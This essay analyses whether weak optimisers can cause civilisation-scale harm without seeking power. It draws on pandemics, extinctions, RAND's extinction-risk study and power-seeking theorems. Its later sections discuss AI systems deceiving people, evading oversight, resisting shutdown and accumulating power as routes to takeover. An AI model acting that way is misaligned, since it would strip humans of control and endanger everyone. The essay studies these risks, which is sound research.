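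The Morris worm of 1988 ran on the machines it infected, and its author never had to buy or control them. The worm kept copying itself after it had done what he wanted, and the extra copies overloaded the machines. By the usual estimate, it infected about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, a much smaller share than Maschmeyer's account suggests. NotPetya also spread far beyond Ukraine by copying itself.

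Whether a self-copying program causes a disaster depends on how many further copies each copy makes before someone removes it. At an average of 0.9, one original leads to about ten copies in all, counting itself, and the outbreak ends. At an average of 1.1, the outbreak may keep growing until it runs short of targets. A slight change in the program, or in how quickly people respond, can therefore turn a nuisance into a disaster. Somebody with little skill could push the average above one without knowing that one is the threshold.

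Some biological cases are worse than the Morris worm. The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) causes chytridiomycosis, a fatal skin disease in amphibians. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* (McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan, 2024) says that Bd came from the Korean peninsula and that the amphibian trade spread it around the world over the last century. Citing the global assessment by Scheele and colleagues (2019), it says Bd has endangered about 500 species and driven more than 70 to extinction. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* puts the number of extinctions at 90.

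The fungus had evolved to grow on amphibian skin and to spread, and wiping out unfamiliar frog species on other continents was a by-product. It still relied on a great deal of earlier optimisation, since evolution had already shaped its means of infection. The amphibian trade carried it to those continents.

The figures for Bd are less certain than they look. In *Examining the Evidence for Chytridiomycosis in Threatened Amphibian Species*, Heard, Smith and Ripp (2011) checked the threatened and extinct species that assessors had listed as at risk from chytridiomycosis, and found confirmed cases of the disease in only 14% of them. Assessors had often listed it as a precaution. But few people were looking for the fungus while many of these species declined, and researchers can't test the resistance of species that are already extinct.

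### Why diseases seldom wipe out their hosts

Even on the higher count, Bd has wiped out only about 1% of the roughly 8,400 known amphibian species. Researchers have found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 species tested, so most species that catch it survive. Disease is an uncommon cause of extinction in general. In 2006 Smith and colleagues could attribute only 31 of 833 plant and animal extinctions to infectious disease, or just under 4%. McCallum and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, because pathogens are hard to detect and much of the evidence disappears with the species.

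One reason is that many diseases spread less easily as their hosts thin out. Suppose each infected frog at first infects three others, the rate of spread depends on how crowded the frogs are, and every infection is fatal. Once only a third of the frogs remain uninfected, each new case leads on average to no more than one other, and the outbreak begins to shrink. In the simplest model of an epidemic, the share s of the population that escapes infection satisfies:

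s = e^(−R₀(1 − s))

R₀ is the number of others that each case infects at the start of an outbreak. With R₀ = 3, about 6% of the frogs escape infection. In a population of a million, that leaves about 60,000 frogs, so the species survives even though the disease kills every frog it infects. In a population of 20, it leaves only about one.

McCallum and colleagues summarise three conditions, given by De Castro and Bolker (2005), under which a disease can still exterminate its host. One is that the host population is very small, so that it can die out by chance, as with the 20 frogs. Another is that the disease has a *reservoir*, another species or life stage that carries it without dying and keeps infecting the vulnerable hosts. Bd has several, including tadpoles and more tolerant species of frog. On Christmas Island, two native species of rat apparently died out within a decade of the arrival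 of black rats in 1899. The likely cause is a parasite common in black rats, since museum specimens of the native rats contain traces of it only if they were collected after the black rats arrived.

The remaining condition is that transmission does not depend on how crowded the hosts are. Animals may seek out mates however few remain, so a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading in a shrinking population. Tasmanian devils have a contagious cancer that they pass on by biting, often during mating. The 2006 paper *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* warned that the cancer might drive the devils to extinction, although its authors knew of no single-host pathogen that had wiped out its host species. The devils have survived so far, and McCallum and colleagues report rapid evolution in genes related to resistance.

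This condition may matter for people too. According to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, blood-test data for various human infections are roughly consistent with transmission that does not depend on population density. People seek company even where few others live, so a shrinking population may protect them less than the frog example suggests.

Natural selection also does not favour pathogens that kill every host. It favours the strains that spread best, and a strain that kills its hosts too quickly has less time to infect others. But this protection is weak, because selection acts only on current spread. A deadlier strain that spreads faster can replace a milder one, even though the deadlier strain will eventually run out of hosts. A pathogen with a reservoir also loses little when one of its host species disappears.

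Hosts also adapt, as the devils seem to be doing. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* modelled populations facing a new disease and found that extinction was generally more likely if hosts could not adapt and if a reservoir kept reintroducing the infection. Extinction was least likely if hosts could recover and become immune.

### Microbes that changed the planet

Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen as waste from photosynthesis, altered the whole planet without seeking any effect on it. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and it was poisonous to many of the microbes alive at the time. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many kinds died out. The oxygen later made animals possible, so whether the change counts as damage depends on which organisms' survival we treat as the system's function. The change was also extremely slow. Cyanobacteria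 may have been producing oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it accumulated, because iron and volcanic gases reacted with it first.

Microbes may also have contributed to the end-Permian extinction about 252 million years ago, the worst in the fossil record. It eliminated more than 90% of marine species and 75% of land species, according to *Nickel isotopes link Siberian Traps aerosol particles to the end-Permian mass extinction*. Rothman, Fournier and colleagues (2014) argued in *Methanogenic burst in the end-Permian carbon cycle* that a methane-producing microbe, *Methanosarcina*, was responsible.

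*Did a methane burst cause the end Permian extinction* (2014) summarises three kinds of evidence for the proposal that methane from a microbe, *Methanosarcina*, caused the extinction. The amount of carbon in the oceans grew faster than exponentially, as it might if a microbe had found a new source of food. Genetic dating suggested that *Methanosarcina* had acquired a more efficient way of making methane at about that time. Sediments in southern China also showed a sharp rise in nickel, which the microbe needs and which huge volcanic eruptions in Siberia had probably released. MIT News' *Ancient whodunit may be solved* describes the proposed effect of the methane, which was to raise the level of carbon dioxide in the oceans and make them more acidic. This would account for the heavy losses among animals with thick shells.

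Rothman did not claim that this was proof, and later work has challenged most of it. *Potential Role of Acetyl-CoA Synthetase (acs) and Malate Dehydrogenase (mae)* concluded that microbes were able to release large amounts of methane long before the extinction, so a new ability would not explain the timing, although a change in conditions still might. *High temperature methane emissions from Large Igneous Provinces* proposed that the volcanic activity produced methane by heating underground oil, without any microbes. *Massive and rapid predominantly volcanic CO2 emission during the end-Permian mass extinction* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared carbon records from land and sea with a computer model of the Earth and found that carbon dioxide, mostly from the volcanoes, was the likely trigger.

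The volcanic account now seems better supported than the microbial one, though microbes may have added to the harm. Even if Rothman and colleagues are right, the microbes did not act alone, because they needed nickel from the eruptions to grow explosively. The disaster also took a long time to develop, since the eruptions began about 300,000 years before the marine extinction, give or take 126,000 years.

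## From damage to catastrophe for civilisation

Most of the failures described so far left the surrounding world largely intact. CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed fewer than 1% of Windows machines, and most amphibian species that catch Bd survive it. The argument's third step holds at the scale of humanity only if a small failure can grow until it overwhelms people on every continent, including those trying to stop it.

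### What changes with scale

People live in many places, so a disaster may miss some of them. If 100 isolated communities each have an independent 90% chance of dying out in a disaster, the chance that all of them die out is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Turning the disaster into extinction therefore takes another 15 bits of optimisation. If each community has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all is 37%, and extinction takes only 1.4 extra bits rather than 15. Isolation also protects people much less when a single cause, such as a change in the climate, affects every community in the same way, because their fates are then not independent.

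Human extinction is hard to cause because even a few thousand survivors may be enough to prevent it, whereas an antibiotic is hard to find because it has to spare the patient.

Stockpiles protect people for a limited time. A town with a year's food can survive six months without farming or trade, but not two years. People also change their behaviour in an emergency. During an epidemic, frogs go on meeting other frogs, but people can close borders, stay at home and work on a vaccine. To cause extinction, a disaster would have to overcome these protections almost everywhere people live. The review *Extinction of the human species* accepts that extinction may seem unlikely but does not rule it out, because some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

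Scale also makes recovery harder for the defenders. After a storm brings down power lines in one region, crews and spare parts can come from another, but a worldwide disaster leaves no unaffected region to send them. Repair slows further if the disaster incapacitates the people who would do it.

A collapse may still be temporary. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to eight billion in about 925 years. Starting from 4,000 people, it would take about 1,460 years.

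Survivors would have to restore their civilisation as well as their population, but they would not have to rediscover everything. Books, tools and people who know how to use them would play the same role as Bennett's single bacterium in the flask of nutrients, because copying knowledge is much quicker than discovering it.

The long recovery would itself be dangerous. According to RAND's report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a reduced population "will be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". If the survivors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year (an invented figure), they would have about a 40% chance of lasting the 925 years. That is too pessimistic if the danger shrinks as their numbers grow. Still, a disaster that leaves many survivors could eventually lead to extinction, so the number of deaths alone does not determine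 whether a collapse is permanent.

### Cheaper ways to cause destruction

Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* explains that Yudkowsky named this law after Gordon Moore's forecast about the number of transistors on a chip. At that rate, a threshold of 150 would fall to 100 in 75 years, but nobody has measured the threshold and there is no reason to expect it to fall steadily. The serious point is that using a discovery can take much less intelligence than making it.

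The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis*, as the scientist Michael Nielsen summarises it in *ASI existential risk* (2025), is that some undiscovered technology, perhaps an expensive and difficult one, would end humanity once people developed it. Nielsen considers a more extreme version in which the technology is cheap and easy to use. He calls such a technology a *recipe for ruin* and sets the threshold at killing everyone, or perhaps more than 90% of people. He accepts that nobody knows of such a recipe today.

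Nielsen uses fire to show that immense destruction can be cheap, which many people feel is impossible. One person can start a fire for nothing, and it can do billions of dollars of damage. He cites an estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9% of its GDP in 2014, with $273 billion spent on protection and $55 billion lost. Most of the protection is easy to overlook because it is part of the design of buildings.

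Fire shows that a small cause can have large effects. But it is also evidence that people can live with a free and widely available means of destruction, since they have done so for millennia. They have managed this by spending about five times as much on protection as they lose to fire. The example doesn't show whether they could do the same for something a thousand times worse.

Whether a technology is a recipe for ruin also depends on the world around it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a disease can be deadly to one population and harmless to another that is already immune. The order of invention matters too, since a missile is much less dangerous if an effective shield already exists. The worst case would be a recipe that no defence could stop, because the only protection would then be to avoid the research that leads to it.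 Scientists have occasionally done this. In 2024, researchers who had been working towards one kind of artificial organism publicly abandoned the project because they thought the organism might cause mass extinction.

Nielsen's main concern is artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. He expects it to speed up science so much that it quickly finds recipes people might have taken centuries to find, or never found. He also expects it to reduce the expertise needed to follow them. On this view it matters little whether the AI obeys its owners, because an obedient system would give the same destructive ability to anyone who controlled a copy. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but somebody else can remove the training or build a system without it.

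He says the best reply is that societies deal with new dangers as they appear. They would regulate equipment, police its use and have AI to help them. He agrees that this usually works, and says that for every failure, such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely overcame. But he worries that a sudden advance could leave institutions no time to respond. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

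Leahy's mistake shows that a competent expert can dismiss a real danger, but not that such dangers are often cheap to create. Nuclear weapons have not become cheap. Eighty years later, only nine countries have them, and Nielsen himself says the likely reason no private group does is that the necessary material is scarce. He acknowledges that the disagreement comes down largely to intuition about what nature makes possible. He suspects that physicists and chemists have a better sense than economists of how much in nature is still undiscovered.

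Even if he is right, destruction in this case still takes a lot of search overall. A very capable optimiser has to do most of that search to find the recipe before a much less capable one can use it. The recipe is stored optimisation, like the missiles and update systems in the previous section.

### How long a civilisation lasts if many can end it

The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, worked out what would follow if such abilities became common. His model has two quantities. E is the number of actors who could end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. If the actors are independent and one use is enough, the chance that the civilisation is still there after y years is:

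C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half gives the median lifetime:

median lifetime ≈ 0.7 / (E × P)

Suppose medicine comes to depend on a technology that a million people use at work and that any of them could turn against civilisation. Suppose also that each has only a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a year. Then:

- E × P = 1,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.001 a year
- median lifetime = 0.693 / 0.001 = about 690 years
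- chance of the end coming within a century = 1 − 0.999^100 = about 9.5%

Although the actors in this example are extraordinarily trustworthy, the civilisation is more likely than not to end within 700 years. If the number of actors grew by 2% a year, the median time until it ends would fall to about 135 years.

Sotos puts E, the number of actors able to end civilisation, at about 2 today. He counts only the leaders of the United States and Russia, because an actor must be able to deliver the weapon as well as make it. To estimate how high E could rise, he counted the people who had published on genetic techniques over eight years. Nearly 180,000 had written five or more papers. These people might be able to use some future technique to end civilisation, but they are not counted as able to do so now.

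P covers mistakes, gullibility and unsafe design as well as malice, so the model applies to optimisers that do harm as a by-product. Sotos also allows for actors that are machines. An AI system with access to the right equipment would add one to E, and a million copies that behaved independently would add a million. But copies of one program would often make the same mistake at the same time, so they might behave more like a single actor with a higher P.

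The median of about 690 years depends on the assumption that the technology never fails. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the median rises to about 69,000 years. The model also doesn't account for what people would learn from the 99 failures.

Sotos gives several reasons why defences might not bring E down to zero. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, some attack would remain possible for a million years. A defence in a laboratory also protects nobody until people manufacture it, distribute it and decide to use it. These are good reasons to expect gaps in the defences, but they don't show that an attack exploiting a gap would end civilisation every time.

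He also claims that letting P vary around its average can only shorten the lifetime. That is true if P differs between actors, since one person determined to use the technology has a P of 1, but not if all actors share a single P whose value is uncertain. If this shared P is equally likely to be zero or two in a billion, its average is still one in a billion, but the chance of surviving the first 690 years is about 62% rather than 50%, and the chance of never ending this way is 50%. Sotos's result that only one civilisation in 10^24 would last 56,000 years therefore requires the danger to be real and the same for every civilisation.

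### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

For RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change. According to Scientific American, they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as a counterexample.

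| Route | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction, even with all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads |
| Disease | Could not rule it out, but isolated communities would be very hard to reach |
| Climate | A true extinction threat if someone deliberately made enough of the most potent greenhouse gases, though AI's part in this was unclear |

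The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming was judged insufficient because people could move towards the poles. Deliberate warming would need large-scale industry and a way to hide it from the rest of the world.

From these cases the researchers derived four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
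- the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it had gone

They hold that without all four the attempt would fail. The last is easy to overlook, but most disasters that killed the majority of people would also shut down the power stations and data centres that AI depends on, before it could pursue the survivors. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI systems would still have to do much better to cause such an outcome, and its list overlaps with RAND's: plan over long periods without help, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist attempts to shut them down. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so AI systems may be getting closer to these abilities.

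A low-capability optimiser fails this test almost by definition, because it does not plan far ahead. Vermeer also says none of the scenarios could happen by accident. If he is right, the argument's conclusion is false for extinction by any of these three routes.

Causing damage could still take less optimisation than building when the catastrophe is a lesser one. Vermeer calls a nuclear war that used every warhead "cataclysmic", and starting one would not require an AI that could run its own power stations. A false alarm that got past every check would be enough, because the arsenals already exist. A weak optimiser might therefore be able to cause a catastrophe of this kind, but almost certainly not a more severe one.

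RAND examined three known routes, but no list of scenarios can cover every possible one, and Nielsen worries most about routes that people have not thought of. His position has a weakness too, because no amount of failed searching could count against a danger that nobody can describe. The four requirements fit an AI acting largely by itself. A human group using AI as an adviser would supply the objective and some of the physical access, but it would still have to reach everyone else and outlast them.

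Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI which had taken control would not need to hurry and could cause extinction with quite simple technology. This is plausible, but the difficult step would then be taking control, which no weak optimiser could be expected to do.

### Destruction that someone first has to build

A weapon that can kill millions is itself a complex system. Its makers need the right materials, equipment, skills and means of delivery, and a failure in any of these can ruin the attempt. This puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the weapons programme is also easier to break than to build.

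The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more of what such a programme needs than almost any other private group. Nielsen writes that it began in 1987 and had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with real expertise in science and technology. Its leaders at first predicted the end of the world, then began trying to cause it after they failed to win political power in 1990. They set up programmes to develop chemical and biological weapons and bought a sheep station in Australia to look for uranium.

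The cult released its weapons several times, with limited success, killing dozens of people and harming thousands. According to the historian Charles Townshend, whom Nielsen cites, police raids found enough nerve agent to kill more than four million people. The cult had not released this stock, and killing that many people would also have required getting the poison to them. The raids also show that a large programme risks being stopped.

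Nielsen instead sees Aum as proof that some people want to end the world and that they lacked the competence to do it, which AI might supply. Aum's failures fit both readings. Money, staff and several years were not enough for one group in the 1990s, but we cannot tell from this how much the group would have gained from better advice.

The best direct evidence on that is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete a set of biological tasks, which stood in for the skills of a complex procedure that could be misused. The experimenters randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that would normally block dangerous requests.

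Four people with the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants with the models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. The researchers later pooled the results and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

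The main result is weaker evidence of no effect than it seems. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed, but so few did in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result does make a very large benefit from those models unlikely. But they date from mid-2025, newer models are better, and the participants may not have known how to use the models well.

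Real attempts would also be harder than the trial, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a whole. But nine of 153 novices did complete the core sequence, which corresponds to a barrier of only about 4 bits. If thousands of people tried, a barrier of that size would stop most of them but far from all, so the protection must come mainly from the difficulties the trial left out. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments already rely too heavily on the difficulty of acquiring practical skills.

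### Why it has not happened yet

No one has destroyed civilisation, but the record is too short to be strong evidence that doing so is very difficult. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years. If the yearly risk of a civilisation-ending war had been 1%, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been 45%. At a yearly risk of 0.1% the chance would have been 92%, and at about 5% it would have been below 2%. A very high yearly risk is therefore unlikely, but we can't tell from the record whether the risk has been moderate or tiny.

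We also can't tell from the record whether people have lacked the means or the motive. In Sotos's model, the record constrains only the product of E, the number of actors with the means, and P, the chance that each will use them. The leaders of two nuclear powers have had the means without wanting to use them, while Aum Shinrikyo had the motive without adequate means. Schneier argues that terrorist attacks are rare because there are few terrorists, which attributes the rarity mostly to a low P. This matters because new technology can change one quantity without the other. If the world has been safe because few actors were capable, a technology that makes a million people capable removes that protection. If nearly everyone has an extremely small P, the same technology still raises the risk in proportion to the number who have it, but from a much lower level.

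Survivorship complicates the inference further. Every surviving civilisation has a history without extinction, however lucky it was. It is hard to say how far people should discount their own survival as evidence for this reason, but they clearly can't treat it like an ordinary run of successful trials.

This explanation does not cover smaller disasters, because one that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses. If mass destruction were easy at every scale, history should contain many deliberate mid-sized attacks by small groups, and it doesn't. Accidents are a little less reassuring. Sotos cites a pandemic in the late 1970s that came from an organism preserved in a laboratory, and the organism's descendants circulated for 30 years. The pandemic spread worldwide, apparently without anyone intending it to, and civilisation survived. Spreading harm worldwide may therefore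 be much easier than making civilisation collapse.

Evidence from any other civilisations would not be biased by our own survival. Sotos suggests that the apparent absence of aliens might mean that technological societies usually destroy themselves. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that, if intelligent life arises readily, the lack of contact implies a typical lifespan of at most about 5,000 years. But the lack of contact could also be because intelligent life is rare, in which case it implies no such limit.

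## Whether catastrophic harm requires gaining power

According to RAND, an AI that set out to kill everyone would need to control physical systems, persuade and deceive people, and keep running without human help. That is a great deal of power. The argument's fourth step is that an optimiser can cause some catastrophes without gaining more power. Whether that is true depends a lot on what counts as power.

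### Measuring power

Carlsmith describes power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, and suggests thinking of it as the number of options an agent has. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned a similar idea into a formula. Their model world consists of states, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. A *reward function* gives each state a number for how good it is by the agent's standards. The power of a state s is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

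power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of (V*(s) − R(s))

R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward at s, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect under R, starting from s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

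Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end receives the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. If it can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it can take the better of two random numbers, so its power is 2/3. With a choice of n such states, all within one step, its power is n / (n + 1), which is 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred.

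*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. By the paper's simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can still produce every set of probabilities it could before, and at least one new one.

### Why a capable agent might seek power

Carlsmith argues that power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition, so an agent that makes plans and understands its situation will usually have some reason to stay in existence, acquire resources, improve its own thinking and prevent changes to its objectives. His example is a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's AI players learned to take control of blocks and ramps. They received rewards only for hiding or finding each other, but the blocks and ramps helped with both.

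Turner and colleagues prove a version of this claim for agents that always choose the best possible action. Suppose such an agent cares only about the long run and must choose between a dead end and a room with two states where it could stay. If the three states have the rewards 1, 2 and 3 in some order, the best state is in the room in four of the six possible orders. The general proof also swaps rewards between states. Whenever a reward function makes the smaller set of options optimal, a swap produces one that makes the larger set optimal. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open, so staying alive is optimal under most reward functions.

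From this they conjecture that very capable agents would tend to resist being switched off and to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They have not proved that this accumulation would come at others' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that arguments like these do not establish most of what they need to. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the usefulness of power for most goals does not show that most agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, as the case for an AI takeover requires.

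He also questions the theorem's reliance on counting states. Imagine replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same proof shows that entering it is the best choice under most reward functions, so people could control dangerous agents by offering them entry. Turner and colleagues could reply that a clever agent would see that all these states are much alike. But then we can no longer predict what the agent will want from the number of states, and they lose their reason for expecting it to avoid being switched off. This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from the theorem, but it leaves open whether real agents will seek power for other reasons.

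Thorstad's test of the language model GPT-4o is less convincing. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, the model declined and gave sensible moral reasons. But a system's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a task, tools and a score to improve.

Tarsney takes a middle position. He proves that an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to prefer greater power in his simplest sense, but finds that many options can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any single outcome to a 25% chance and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will choose the first action, which guarantees success. An agent that only wants one particular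 outcome will choose the second, because ruling out a different outcome would give it only an 11% chance of getting what it wants. Which action gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

He thinks the prediction becomes more reliable as an agent gets closer to absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because almost any goal would make such power attractive. An agent in a complicated world with many rivals has less to gain from seeking power and more to lose.

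These doubts weaken the argument that an agent would take over, but not the fourth step, which does not require an agent to want power. One of them also applies differently to weak optimisers. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad criticises a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against doing so. A low-capability optimiser can fail to grasp those reasons without also having to be clever enough to overpower humanity.

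### How harm and power can be connected

In the familiar account of AI risk, an AI gains control of the world and then uses that power to do something terrible. Tarsney mentions the stock example of an AI turning all the matter in the solar system into paperclips.

Harm can also be a by-product of seeking power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Grace notes that red cubes could satisfy both, but the two will still be in conflict if there isn't enough energy for both projects. An AI that gathered electricity for a harmless purpose could similarly leave people without any.

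In other cases the optimiser causes harm without gaining power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that controls an electrical grid and is meant to supply two towns but, because of a fault in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them during certain storms. It does not break into other computers or resist losing control of the grid. Carlsmith thinks such a system could be quite harmful but poses no threat to the entire future. Only harm of this kind, with no gain in power, supports the fourth step. CrowdStrike's faulty file and the fungus that wiped out frogs both did such harm on a much larger scale.

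Things that copy themselves are harder to classify. The Morris worm reached about 6,000 computers, and a person who controlled that many would have gained a good deal of power. The worm's effects grew as it spread, but it could do only the same few things on 6,000 machines as on one. Carlsmith accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking agents than a leaking nuclear plant is, because they actively spread, but points out that they lack the intelligence to outwit people trying to contain them.

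### Destruction usually leaves fewer options

Breaking things is often a poor way to gain power. Turner and colleagues discuss a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Their theory suggests that, under most reward functions, the best policy avoids breaking the vase immediately, because doing so would strictly reduce the robot's options. If the robot can end up in any of ten places, with the vase either whole or broken, it has 20 possible final states before it breaks the vase and ten afterwards. If it cares only about the long run, its power falls from 20/21 (0.95) to 10/11 (0.91).

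Someone who breaks a vase in a room they share with others also loses the option of having it intact. A person who starts a nuclear war destroys most of what they could have bought, governed or enjoyed, and if they die in it, they have no choices left. Tarsney describes a destroyed agent as having one remaining strategy, doing nothing with probability 1.

An agent can gain power by destroying something that stands in its way, such as a rival. But several people can have full power over the same thing. In Tarsney's example, a group of very deferential friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the pizza. If people want different things and won't give way, one person's power partly depends on others not having it, and destroying their means of resistance may increase that power. However, Thorstad reports an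 argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could also close off options for an AI, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

A capable power-seeker therefore has some reason to keep power stations, factories and perhaps people in working order, at least until it can replace them. This gives little protection against a weak optimiser, because the theorem concerns agents that always choose the best action for their goals. A weak optimiser may smash the vase without considering how it could use it later.

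### Whether access to a trigger is already power

Carlsmith gives the main reason for doubting the fourth step. He accepts that AI systems may cause a lot of harm without seeking power, but thinks the power they already have limits how much, and that they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see why people wouldn't notice and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale. A stronger version of this argument is that anyone able to set off a catastrophe must already be powerful, like Sotala's leader of a nuclear state, so catastrophe without power is close to a contradiction.

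But a trigger may give access to only one outcome. By Turner and colleagues' measure, an agent with ten lasting options has a power of 0.909. Adding an eleventh, a button that destroys a distant city, raises that only to 0.917. A button with a harmless effect would add just as much. If the city could end up in any of a great many ruined states, and the agent couldn't choose which, the button would add almost nothing. The measure depends on which outcomes an agent can choose between, not on how much they affect other people.

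People also give out such access without meaning to make anyone powerful. An employee may have permission to send one kind of update to millions of machines. A company may let a program run a system, or forget to revoke a password. In each case the optimiser can do great harm without acquiring anything, because somebody else built the system and connected it to the rest of the world.

This reply holds for a very weak optimiser, which can't negotiate and so can only use the button to produce a single outcome. A capable agent that understands the button can also threaten to press it, and may get money, obedience or territory in return. Because the threat gives that agent many options, the button gives it real power.

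The access may also be broad, as with Sotala's AI whose makers put it in charge of a corporation. Such a system has power in every ordinary sense, even though it never sought any. The most dangerous triggers usually have several safeguards. An outsider who wanted to start a nuclear war would have to deceive or recruit people at several points, which takes a range of abilities that a weak optimiser lacks.

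Carlsmith's point about correction is strong when harm is slow but weaker when it takes minutes. CrowdStrike's file did not resist correction, but it crashed millions of computers before the company withdrew it. People still repaired most of the damage within days, as Carlsmith would expect of harm with no agent behind it. His objection would fail for civilisation-scale harm only if the damage finished, or started spreading by itself, before people could react, and then proved very hard to undo. A large nuclear exchange might meet those conditions, but few other known triggers clearly do.

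### Sudden destruction and gradual control

Grace argues that superhuman AI might take the future away from people either by destroying humanity rapidly or by gradually accruing power and resources until it controls the future. She lists several ways rapid destruction could become possible, including "highly destructive ideas being available to minds only mildly beyond our own". This is close to Nielsen's recipe for ruin, and it means that how much intelligence an AI would need to destroy humanity is a separate question from how much it would need to take control.

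She doubts that either route is as easy as people suppose. Individuals owe most of what they can do to knowledge and tools that society has built up. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The first atomic bombs took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick. We shouldn't expect an AI somewhat cleverer than one person to produce better weapons than such a large group.

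That is a good argument about inventing weapons, but it applies much less to using them. Whoever gets access to a finished bomb doesn't have to repeat the work of the hundred thousand people who built it. A weak optimiser is therefore more likely to cause sudden destruction with something that already exists than with something it has to invent.

Grace gives different reasons to doubt that AI systems would gradually gain control. The money they earn would probably go to their owners. The systems may have no legal rights, and people have reason not to trust them with important jobs. Even when taking over the universe would help achieve a goal, it would usually take far too much effort and too many resources. These obstacles would slow down a system that was trying to accumulate power, but they wouldn't stop a system from misusing access it already had.

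She also describes machines that push towards a goal without pursuing it consistently. One could consist of a huge number of rules, each for a particular situation. It might tidy a house reliably, but it would have no tendency to look for strange new ways to do so, and so no reason to gather power. The simple trading program is a machine of this kind. It can help to crash a stock exchange by following its rule, even though it will never try to take one over.

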